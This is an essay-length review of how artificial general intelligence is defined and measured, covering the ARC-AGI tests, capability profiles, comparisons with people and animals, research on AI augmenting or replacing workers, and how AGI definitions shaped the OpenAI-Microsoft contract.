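François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, wanted to keep the mathematics but bring people back in. In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he argued that skill is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can buy it. With enough training data or built-in knowledge, a system can become very good at a task without being able to learn anything new. He proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires skill. Very roughly, its intelligence is the average, over a set of tasks, of

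difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill at a new game, the one that needs ten rounds is more intelligent than the one that needs ten thousand.

Even a test that doesn't compare machines with people requires someone to choose the tasks. Chollet thought that no system could be good at every possible task and that human intelligence is also specialised, so he concluded that a test needs a definite scope. He chose tasks within human experience because he thought they were the only ones researchers could sensibly assess.

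His test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of coloured-grid puzzles like those in LeGris and colleagues' study of wrong answers. The puzzles are meant to require only ideas that young children have, such as objects, counting and simple shapes. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version. ARC-AGI-3, the set of small games without instructions, came out in March 2026 and also tests the ability to explore, work out a goal and plan. The designers calibrate the games' difficulty by testing them on human players. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

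By December 2026 machines were close to the maximum score on both newer tests. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results of the foundation's annual competition, in which programs run without internet access. Yi-Chia Chen's Fields Model scored 91.25 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 24.03 per cent for the previous year's winner. Commercial models don't compete under the competition's limits, so their scores below aren't directly comparable.

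| Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, competition | Fields Model | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3, competition | Tufa Labs | 72.56% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, with adapter | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3, with adapter | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |

The set-up makes a large difference. In the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapter also keeps the model's reasoning and condenses long sessions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an earlier result with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which finished all six levels of one game once it could keep its reasoning. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. The adapter seems to allow a fairer comparison with people, who don't forget their reasoning after every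 move.

ARC Prize also counted actions, and on 96 per cent of the levels GPT-6 Astra used fewer than the median person tested. It turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of play.

GPT-6 Astra therefore learns these games with less practice than people need, but that doesn't settle whether it is more intelligent in Chollet's sense. His formula also accounts for what a system knew beforehand, and a language model is trained on far more text than any person has read. Nobody knows how to measure that training and a human childhood on the same scale. Competition scores are also hard to interpret because, by Chollet's reasoning, some of the credit for a high score belongs to the engineers who designed the system. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that combined several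 copies of an open-weight model, files of confirmed and rejected hypotheses, and many ways of saving memory. Frieder attributes its high scores to the combination rather than to any one part.

ARC-AGI-3 could also be scored without a human baseline, by comparing the number of moves a player makes with the smallest number that would win. The human results are still useful because they show that someone could reasonably be expected to solve the puzzle without special knowledge.

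### Percentiles and profiles

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues published in 2023, uses people more directly. It ranks a system by the share of skilled adults it outperforms:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
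| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than every person |

In 2023 Morris and colleagues proposed a separate scale that distinguishes narrow systems from general ones. They rated ChatGPT as only an "emerging" general system and Stockfish as a "superhuman" narrow one. They left out physical tasks and did not consider how a system reaches its answers.

A percentile that ranks a machine against people is easy to understand, but it stops being informative once the machine outperforms everyone. Stockfish and AlphaZero both play chess better than any human, so they get the same percentile, although AlphaZero beat Stockfish in a match. Chess ratings can distinguish them because the engines play each other. As machines overtake people at more tasks, researchers will need more measures that compare machines with each other.

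*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and divides this into ten abilities worth 10 points each. The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together in people.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
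|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The scores are more than a year old, and newer models would probably do better, at least on reasoning. The profile is still useful because it shows weaknesses that a benchmark of hard problems would miss. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none for storing new memories, which a tester might check by asking it to repeat a grocery list from an earlier day. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers can hide such gaps with workarounds they call "capability contortions". A model can appear to remember a long project if someone gives it all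 the documents each time, and a search tool can make up for its unreliable recall of facts.

The total score is less convincing than the profile of ten separate scores. Hendrycks and colleagues weight the abilities equally to reward breadth, but acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable. If memory storage counted for a fifth of the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest, GPT-5's score would fall from 57 to about 51. The researchers also compare the mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts. Taken literally, that comparison would make the lowest of the ten scores the total, and both models would get zero. The researchers note that a system could score 90 per cent overall and still have a kind of amnesia, and recommend reporting the whole profile.

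Human tests can also mislead when the subject is a machine. Legg and Hutter pointed out in 2007 that intelligence tests rest on the assumption that the test-taker isn't just a collection of special methods for answering them. That assumption is safe for people but not for computers. Abilities that go together in people may also not go together in machines. A person who can do university mathematics can normally remember yesterday's conversation, so psychologists rarely need to check both, but GPT-5's scores show that a machine may have one ability without the other.

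*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that Hendrycks and colleagues can't quietly change their list of abilities to get the result they want, because they took it from established psychology. It adds that they still decide how to adapt the tests, treat memory, weight the abilities and combine the scores, and that those decisions can determine whether a system counts as AGI.

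In 2026 Google DeepMind proposed its own cognitive framework, also with ten abilities. Some, such as attention, social cognition and awareness of one's own thinking, have no separate score in Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme. Researchers would give the same tasks to AI systems and to a broad sample of adults, then report where each system falls in the range of human results for each ability. This avoids the need for a single total, and it compares systems with real people instead of an imagined well-educated adult.

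### When people disagree with the answer key

People don't always give the answers that test designers expect. Ying and colleagues checked this with nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, dark humour, morality and what other people believe. Each benchmark has one official answer per question. The researchers took 30 questions from each and collected 2,685 responses from 117 people. Participants moved a slider from 0 to 100 for each possible answer instead of choosing one, then used another slider to say how confident they were.

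On average, participants agreed with the official answer 69.7 per cent of the time. Agreement was highest on simple ethical questions, at 88 per cent. It was 73 per cent for irony and 72 per cent for whether an act was morally permissible. On a benchmark that asks whether a remark is supportive, it was 45 per cent, which is worse than guessing. That benchmark labels the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but people gave it an average of 69 out of 100 for supportiveness.

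A model with a perfect score on these benchmarks would therefore agree with the people who wrote the answers much more than the public does. That may be worthwhile, but it doesn't make the model human-like. Replacing the official answer with the majority's would fix only part of the problem. Suppose seven people in ten find a joke funny. A model that always calls it funny would get full marks, while a model that calls it funny 70 per cent of the time would get a lower mark even though it matches the human split exactly.

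Many participants chose a position in the middle of the scale and rated their confidence as high, so their answers didn't simply reflect uncertainty. On some questions about irony, participants split into two confident groups. A test of human-likeness has to distinguish these cases, because an average of 50 could come from a hundred people who think a remark is half ironic or from two groups of fifty who are sure of opposite answers.

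The study is limited by its small number of responses, about ten per question, and by its use of a single online recruitment site. Some of the disagreement may also be due to confusing questions. Ying and colleagues chose subjects where opinions vary, so their result is weak evidence about tests of mathematics. For the subjects they studied, it suggests that many researchers were comparing machines with an answer key when they thought they were comparing them with people.

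Using psychologists' own tests on machines has problems. In the best-known test of whether a child understands other minds, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look. Several researchers have given language models versions of this story, but the models have probably read it many times, along with the right answer. The test also covers only a small part of understanding other minds. One review counted 220 tasks and measures that psychologists had used to study this ability.

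### Who decides what counts?

Every measure so far has required somebody to choose the tasks or their weights. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that these choices always express values. They say intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes something and judges it to be good. Health is another example. Nobody can define either without deciding what is desirable, so defining AGI is partly a political and social question.

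Decisions about what to value appear throughout the literature on machine intelligence. OpenAI's definition of AGI and Nilsson's employment test both count paid work, which treats unpaid work as less important. Mustafa Suleyman has suggested testing whether an AI can turn $100,000 into $1 million. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested asking a machine to go into an unfamiliar house and make coffee. A machine could pass either test and fail the other, and which result matters more depends on whether someone wants it to invest money or help around the house.

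"Levels of AGI" looks more neutral, because Morris and colleagues say they want a common language for comparing systems, assessing risks and measuring progress. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that the best scale for one of these purposes may not be the best for the others. A scale for assessing risk depends on which risks the designer takes most seriously. They also find it puzzling that "Levels of AGI" excludes physical tasks, which are no harder to measure than mental ones.

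Most tests also examine one system working alone. Researchers could instead measure what a group can do, or how much better a person works with a machine than without it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think such tests might lead developers to build quite different systems. They also want a wider range of people to help decide what AI should be able to do.

Legg and Hutter's formula includes no human tasks, but it still depends on a judgment about what counts as intelligence. An agent gets credit for achieving goals but not for asking whether they are worth achieving, so a machine that efficiently covered the world in paperclips could score very well. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that someone could equally well regard choosing good goals as part of intelligence.

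The argument is persuasive about general intelligence, though values affect which measurements people take without determining the results. Doctors make a value judgement when they decide what blood pressure counts as unhealthy, but the reading itself is a fact. Similarly, whether GPT-5 remembers yesterday's grocery list is a fact, but deciding that such memory is worth a tenth of general intelligence, or that a total of 100 deserves the name AGI, is a value judgement. The argument is weaker for narrow abilities. A chess rating involves a decision to care about chess, but two people who disagree about its importance will still agree on who won a game.

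### Animals as a comparison

Some researchers want to compare machines with animals as well as people. Ying and colleagues cite, among others, the groups of Konstantinos Voudouris and Sunayana Rane, which recommend borrowing methods from the study of animal minds. Scientists in that field can't explain a task to their subjects or assume that a subject solves it as a person would, so they have had to develop experiments that rule out simpler explanations.

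The best-known warning is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported that Hans succeeded only when he could see someone who knew the answer. The horse was responding to the questioner's tiny, unintentional movements. A language model that correctly answers a question about the story of Sally and Anne may also be relying on a clue the tester hasn't noticed. Testers can check for this in the same way, by changing one feature at a time and seeing whether the model still succeeds.

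Animal research also supplies tasks that don't depend on language. In 2019 Matthew Crosby, Benjamin Beyret and colleagues launched the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which programs controlled a simple creature searching for food in a virtual arena. In some tests the food rolled behind a wall, and the program had to act as if the food still existed. The entrants didn't see the tests in advance. The best programs of the time could usually reach food in plain view but were much less reliable when it was hidden, a difference that a single score for food collected wouldn't have shown.

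Comparisons among animals also cast doubt on the idea of a single scale of intelligence with people at the top. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported that Ayumu, a young chimpanzee, did better than university students at remembering the positions of numbers flashed on a screen for about a fifth of a second. People later matched him after practising, so this may not be a difference in ability, but nobody would have concluded from the students' first results that they were less intelligent than a chimpanzee. Dogs usually fail the mirror test, in which an animal has to notice a mark on its own body, but they rely heavily on smell and do better on versions that use scent. A machine may likewise fail a test because the test's designer assumed human senses or habits.

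Researchers who compare machines with animals still have to choose the tasks and decide how much each one, such as finding hidden food, should count. Most of the tasks also suit creatures that have bodies and need to eat. The method is least useful for the abilities that now matter most commercially, such as writing software or checking contracts, because no animal has them. Researchers can usually test that work directly, by running the program or asking whether the contract protects the client.

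## Does the human-like target favour replacing workers?

Developers tend to build systems that do well on their tests, so comparing machines with people may affect jobs as well as research. A machine that does well in such a comparison can do something that an employer already pays a person to do. Critics of the human-like target argue that it steers AI towards automation (using a machine in place of a person) and away from augmentation (using it to extend what a person can do). They are partly right, but the effect on workers depends more on which tasks the machine takes over, and whether the rest of the job still needs a person, than on what the designers were aiming at.

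### Better thinkers instead of artificial ones

Augmentation is almost as old a goal as AI. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider described trying to record what he did during the hours he regarded as work. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think, through tasks such as searching for information and plotting graphs. It once took him several hours to convert six sets of measurements into comparable form, and only a few seconds to compare them. He was embarrassed to find that he chose problems largely by how much clerical work they would take.

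Licklider admitted that one man's diary was slight evidence, but it suggested a division of labour in which people would set goals, ask questions and judge results, while computers did the searching, calculating and plotting in between. He took the word "symbiosis" from biology, where it describes two unlike organisms living in close association, such as the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. Computers were fast and accurate and people were flexible, so a computer that thought just as people do would have had less to add.

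Licklider didn't expect the partnership to last for ever, and he conceded that machines would dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone wouldn't do much thinking of military importance before 1980. He therefore allowed five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

Two years later the engineer Douglas Engelbart set out a fuller programme in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). He imagined an architect designing a building on a screen with the help of a computer "clerk". The clerk redraws the hillside as the architect plans the excavation, and calculates that one window will reflect the sun onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Engelbart wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person with tools, language and methods. If that system could solve problems that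 an unaided person could not, he was willing to say that the system had the amplified intelligence.

Much of what Engelbart imagined is now ordinary office software, and none of it required a machine that resembled a person. He also described a writing machine that could copy and rearrange passages, and he expected easier revision to help people develop more complicated ideas. Word processors later helped writers, but they also let many managers do without typists.

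Hayes and Ford belonged to this tradition in asking for machines that extend human abilities, and other critics have since revived it. In his 2018 essay "Artificial Intelligence: The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet", the machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan called the founders' project "human-imitative AI". He thought it a worthy scientific goal but objected to making it the technology's main purpose. He pointed out that brains aren't the only intelligent systems people could learn from. A city's restaurants, for example, have the ingredients they need every day, although nobody plans the whole supply. Some problems also involve many people at once. If a navigation app sends every driver down the same fast road, it creates a traffic jam, and imitating one driver's judgement better won't help. Jordan would let drivers in a hurry pay more for the faster route.

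The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman distinguishes two goals of AI research. Emulation means building machines that match human abilities, and it tends to produce robots and software "teammates". Application means using the same techniques to make products that people control. Shneiderman wants these products to have high levels of both automation and human control, which he treats as separate scales, although designers had long assumed that more of one meant less of the other. A phone camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure automatically while the user decides what to photograph. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes Shneiderman's work as the most forceful modern version of Engelbart's vision.

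### Brynjolfsson's trap

In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson turned the preference for augmentation into an argument about power:

1. A machine that copies an ability people already have is a substitute for the workers who sell that ability.
2. Workers who are easy to replace have less bargaining power. Much of their power comes from knowledge that is in their heads and that nobody else can own. Once that knowledge is in a machine, the machine's owner controls it.
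3. Income and wealth move towards the owners, and political influence follows.
4. Everyone else depends on the owners' goodwill and has no way to change the arrangement. This is the trap.

A government could tax the owners and share out the money, but Brynjolfsson doubts this would last, because people whose work is no longer needed would have little power to stop the owners from ending it. He compares it to free trade, where economists expected the winners to compensate the losers, but the winners gained power and went back on the bargain.

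He thinks researchers, managers and governments all lean towards automation. Researchers like to copy human abilities because a person doing a task proves that it is possible. Managers find it simpler to replace a worker with a machine at one task than to redesign the business, and labour is the biggest cost in most budgets. Governments tax work more heavily than capital. In 2021 the top US federal rate was 37 per cent on wages and 20 per cent on long-term capital gains. If one company makes a billion dollars in profit with a thousand employees and another makes the same profit with none, the government collects more tax from the first company's business, because it also receives payroll taxes and the workers' income taxes.

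Of the motives for replacing workers, only the researchers' comes from the human-like target. Managers would want to cut their wage bills without it. A machine also doesn't have to be human-like to replace someone. *The Turing Transformation* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2023) gives the example of the automatic telephone switch, which Almon Strowger invented in the nineteenth century. It worked nothing like a human operator, but it almost eliminated a job that had once employed more than 200,000 Americans. Brynjolfsson prefers the term "human-like" to "human-level" because intelligence has many dimensions, yet his argument applies to any machine that does an existing job well enough, whatever its method.

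Brynjolfsson's historical case for augmentation is persuasive. If the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece, from herding sheep to bloodletting, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and clay pots but no modern medicine. Most of the economic value created since then has come from new goods and services, and Brynjolfsson cites an estimate that 60 per cent of people work in occupations that didn't exist in 1940. In a 2018 study, he and two colleagues also looked at 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task. That study predates today's language models, so it is less reassuring now.

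### Which arrangement would a firm choose?

Suppose a worker makes 100 units a day for a daily wage of *w*. A machine alone makes 95 and costs a tenth as much, and the two together make 130. The firm has room for only one of these arrangements. If each unit sells for *p*, the firm's daily profit is 100*p* − *w* with the worker, 95*p* − 0.1*w* with the machine, and 130*p* − 1.1*w* with both.

| Price per unit | Daily wage | Profit with worker | Profit with machine | Profit with pair | Firm chooses |
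|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $200 | $800 | $930 | $1,080 | Pair |
| $10 | $400 | $600 | $910 | $860 | Machine |
| $20 | $400 | $1,600 | $1,860 | $2,160 | Pair |
| $5 | $200 | $300 | $455 | $430 | Machine |

The pair makes 35 more units than the machine alone, so the firm keeps the worker only if 35*p* is more than *w*. At $10 a unit, the most it will pay is $350 a day. Before the machine existed, it could have paid up to $1,000 without making a loss. Even a worker who keeps the job has therefore lost most of their bargaining power, despite being more productive than before.

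Taxes can lead a firm to choose a machine over a worker. A wage of $330 is below the limit, but the employer's 7.65 per cent share of US payroll tax raises the worker's cost to about $355, which is above it, so the firm will prefer the machine.

The researchers' target can also matter. If they improve the machine alone from 95 units to 120 and the pair stays at 130, the worker adds only 10 units and the limit falls to $100. If they instead improve the pair from 130 to 155 and the machine alone stays at 95, the worker adds 60 units and the limit rises to $600. Both improvements add 25 units, but a benchmark that tests the machine alone would measure only the first.

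The example leaves out the rest of the market. Competitors with the same machine may drive down the price, which lowers the limit further. Lower prices may also attract so many customers that firms hire more people. Brynjolfsson notes that jet engines let each pilot carry far more passengers, and that air travel then grew so much that the number of pilots rose.

### When automating one person's skill helps another

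Agrawal and colleagues deny that an engineer's intention to automate a task determines who gains. In their model, a job consists of two tasks, only one of which needs a rare skill. In an invented example, a skilled worker who does both tasks produces $100 of output a day, and everyone else earns $40 a day outside the industry. An AI system then takes over the skilled task.

Any worker can now spend the whole day on the ordinary task, which would double output per worker to $200 if splitting the job wasted nothing. Suppose the split wastes 40 per cent, leaving $120, and the AI costs $36. Under the model's assumptions, workers are scarce enough to receive all of the remaining $84 each. With one skilled worker and two others, total pay rises from at most $180 to $252. The two others earn more than twice as much as before, while the skilled worker earns up to $16 less.

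If every worker already had the rare skill, the same machine would leave each with $84 instead of as much as $100, and no worker would gain. Agrawal and colleagues call this the Turing Trap and the opposite case the Turing Transformation. Their model also supports part of Brynjolfsson's argument, because the threat of using AI can lower skilled workers' pay even if no firm adopts it.

Their clearest real example is London's taxi drivers, who since 1865 have had to pass a test on the city's streets. Most study for three or four years. Navigation apps gave a similar ability to anyone with a phone. Taxi drivers' wages fell, but drivers who didn't know the streets could now work for companies such as Uber. The software copied a human skill, yet it augmented far more drivers than it harmed. Conversely, a tool meant to augment people may increase inequality if it mainly helps those with rare, well-paid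 skills.

This argument depends on automation leaving some ordinary task for people to do. Navigation apps created work because cars still needed drivers, and a self-driving car removes that work too. Agrawal and colleagues' reply to Brynjolfsson is therefore good for machines that automate particular skills, but weaker for human-level AI, which could also do the remaining tasks.

### What has happened to workers so far?

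The best-known evidence comes from customer support. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, which let them compare agents who had it with agents who did not yet have it. The assistant suggested replies that agents could use, edit or ignore. Agents with access resolved 15 per cent more issues an hour on average. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) reports the same figure. New and less skilled agents improved the most. The most skilled became only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little.

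The researchers found signs that the assistant had spread the best agents' habits to the other agents. This is augmentation, but it also moved the best agents' knowledge into software they didn't own, as Brynjolfsson had warned. The study measured productivity, so it doesn't show how many agents the company would eventually need.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service. AI help shortened chats and raised customers' ratings, but the researchers detected no fall in the number of customers who had to try again. They also found signs that the AI help disrupted the best agents' work.

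In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the pair did worse than the better of the two working alone. Pairs tended to gain when the person was better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 69 per cent. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the pair 90 per cent. People who are good at a task may also be better at judging when to trust the AI.

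Most of those experiments predate today's chatbots, so the averages are out of date. The pattern is still a problem for augmentation, because machines have since become better than people at many more tasks.

Findings on employment are mixed. In August 2025 Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen examined payroll records for millions of American workers. Among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, employment had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people used AI to automate work, which fits the Turing Trap. The researchers controlled for changes affecting whole firms but could not rule out every other cause, such as the end of the technology industry's hiring boom.

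In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records. They reported in 2025 that chatbots had made almost no difference to pay or hours by the end of 2024, ruling out average effects larger than 1 per cent. In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed American workers, though hiring of young people into those jobs seemed to have slowed. These results are compatible, because a firm can stop hiring beginners long before it dismisses anyone.

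### Should benchmarks test people and machines together?

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, argue that testing AI alone encourages developers to replace people. They want researchers to test teams of people and AI as well. For programming, they suggest using real problems from open-source software to compare people alone, AI alone, people working with AI in real time, and people and AI working at separate times. Researchers would record how many problems each arrangement solved and how long it took. They would also check whether people accepted the right suggestions, and whether they programmed better afterwards without the AI.

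Tests of people using AI are slow and expensive, and the results depend on how good the participants are at using it. Kulveit and colleagues would still test AI alone for quick screening, use simulated people during early design, and save real participants mainly for systems close to release. They acknowledge that simulated people probably show too little tiredness and bias.

Testing people and AI together can reveal effects that testing them separately would miss. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed that the most accurate AI isn't always the best partner, because people may work better with a less accurate system whose mistakes they can predict. Zenan Chen and Jason Chan found that a language model helped non-experts when it commented on their writing, but made experts' work worse when it wrote the main draft.

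But a good team score does not guarantee that the worker is still needed. Kulveit and colleagues ask how much more a person can achieve with AI than without it, which is 30 units for the firm in the earlier example. If a machine made 200 units with or without a worker, that figure would rise to 100, yet the firm would have no reason to employ the worker. Researchers should therefore also report how much better the team does than the machine alone, which the proposed comparison would let them calculate.

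Even calling AI a teammate is controversial. Shneiderman fears that designing it as one will weaken human control. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, answers that AI can be both a tool and a collaborator, as long as people keep the final authority. In medicine, though, keeping that authority could make results worse.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* reports a study, published in *Science* on October 22, 2026, of an AI system called MAI-DxO. The system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. The AI was right on 83 per cent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36 per cent for the physicians, who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 per cent.

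These figures compare the AI with physicians working without it, so they don't show how well a physician would do with its help. Suppose a physician sees the AI's diagnosis in 100 of the hard cases and makes the final decision. The AI is right in 83 of them. If the physician wrongly overrules a tenth of those correct diagnoses, about eight are lost, and the physician has to correct about half of the AI's 17 mistakes just to get back to 83 per cent. This will probably be difficult for someone who is right in 36 per cent of such cases, unless the AI's mistakes are in cases that people find easier.

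An earlier trial supports this concern. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues gave diagnostic cases to 50 physicians, half of whom could use GPT-4. Those with the model scored 76 per cent, barely more than the 74 per cent scored by those without it, even though the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

A team test might therefore show that the AI should diagnose some cases alone. That finding would be useful to a hospital, even if it disappointed people who hoped such tests would protect jobs. It might also lead to better designs, such as a system that flags its least certain diagnoses so that physicians can concentrate on those cases.

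Diagnosis is only part of a doctor's work, though. Brynjolfsson counted 26 tasks in a radiologist's job besides reading mammograms, including comforting patients and planning their care with other doctors. *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (Vallor, 2024) similarly argues that a machine shouldn't be called superhuman for solving problems faster if it lacks empathy and moral intelligence. By Agrawal and colleagues' reasoning, automating diagnosis could make those other skills more valuable and let nurses do work that now requires a physician. It could also weaken physicians' bargaining power, whether or not the AI reasons as they do.

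## How does the target shape what laboratories and funders pursue?

A few companies make most of the machines that replace or help workers, and several of them say they are trying to build AGI. That aim has shaped some of their decisions, most visibly a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft. But competition for customers explains much of what critics blame on the pursuit of AGI, and some of the alternative goals these critics propose are just as vague.

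### What the laboratories say they are building

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most paid work. The definition matters because the company attached a promise to it. If a safety-conscious project with suitable values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". To keep the promise, OpenAI's leaders would have to recognise when another laboratory was close to AGI. They haven't always used the same definition. A 2024 copy of OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes systems that are "generally smarter than humans", which a machine could be without being able to do most paid work.

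Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, two of Google DeepMind's founders, instead define AGI by mental abilities, but they require different levels of ability. In an interview summarised in StationLM's *Google DeepMind*, Legg said that "minimal AGI" can do "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". The Decoder reports that his scale continues to "full AGI", which also covers exceptional achievements such as composing symphonies and developing new scientific theories. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

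Hassabis means the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed an "Einstein Test", according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'*. Researchers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Passing would be strong evidence of originality, but failing would show little, because almost every physicist of the time would have failed too. The test would also be hard to run, since far less text survives from before 1912 than language models now train on, and researchers would have to keep all later physics out of the training data.

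Legg's test for minimal AGI is more practical. A system would first have to pass a broad set of typical human tasks. Teams of people with full access to it would then spend months looking for an ordinary task it couldn't do. As in the Turing test, the system passes if the examiners find nothing, but Legg's examiners would have far more time and access than a judge in a five-minute chat.

The choice of definition can move the date of AGI by years. Google vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas, interviewed by Musser for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models because language lets people ask a machine to do almost anything. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, also said AGI had arrived. *Evaluating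 Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition or a test. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Legg called such announcements premature.

Brockman's statement is hard to defend under OpenAI's charter. Two months later, the improved GPT-6.2 Astra did not meet the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees on any of the tasks Epoch tested. One research group's work is a small sample of all paid work, but a machine that outperformed people at most jobs would probably have managed some of it. Huang also has a commercial interest, because AI companies buy Nvidia's chips.

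### How AGI came to mean 100 billion dollars

In 2019 OpenAI needed money for computing power and agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft's commercial rights would end if OpenAI achieved AGI (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). This condition fitted OpenAI's mission because it kept the most powerful technology out of one company's hands. It also required lawyers to define AGI in the contract. They used the definition in OpenAI's charter almost word for word, according to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, which describes the 36-page agreement that came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

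Both sides of a contract need to be able to check its conditions, but there is no agreed way to check whether a machine is better than people at most kinds of valuable work. OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Fortune (2025) reports that this gave OpenAI possible leverage over Microsoft, which reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement had added a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would meet it only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profit, the maximum its earliest investors were entitled to. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the systems would also have to outperform people at most commercially valuable work.

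The $100 billion figure came from the limit on investors' returns, not from a theory of intelligence. Profit also depends on more than a machine's ability. If OpenAI built a machine that could do every job and a competitor gave away an equally good one six months later, OpenAI's machine might never earn $100 billion, even though it would meet the charter's definition. The condition gave Microsoft some protection, because OpenAI could no longer end the arrangement before its investors had a prospect of being paid.

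The companies revised the terms twice more, as OpenAI (2025) and OpenAI (2026) announced.

| Agreement | Who or what settles whether AGI has arrived | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI, using the charter's definition | Microsoft's rights to later technology |
| 2023, as reported | OpenAI, with a profit test of about $100 billion | Microsoft's rights to later technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, with an independent expert panel to verify | Microsoft's exclusive rights, its share of revenue and some research rights |
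| April 2026 | Not mentioned | Nothing in the announced terms |

The October 2025 agreement already made AGI less important to Microsoft, which kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. The agreement also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI itself, but limited the computing power it could use if it did so with OpenAI's technology before anyone declared AGI. The disputed term "AGI" had therefore helped determine what Microsoft was allowed to build.

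Under the April 2026 terms, OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The total is capped, at $38 billion according to GeekWire, which cites The Information. Willison infers from the quoted phrase that the AGI clause no longer applies. That seems right, although OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention AGI. The payments now depend on a date and a cap rather than on a judgement about intelligence. By September, Brockman could suggest that AGI had arrived without costing Microsoft anything under the published terms.

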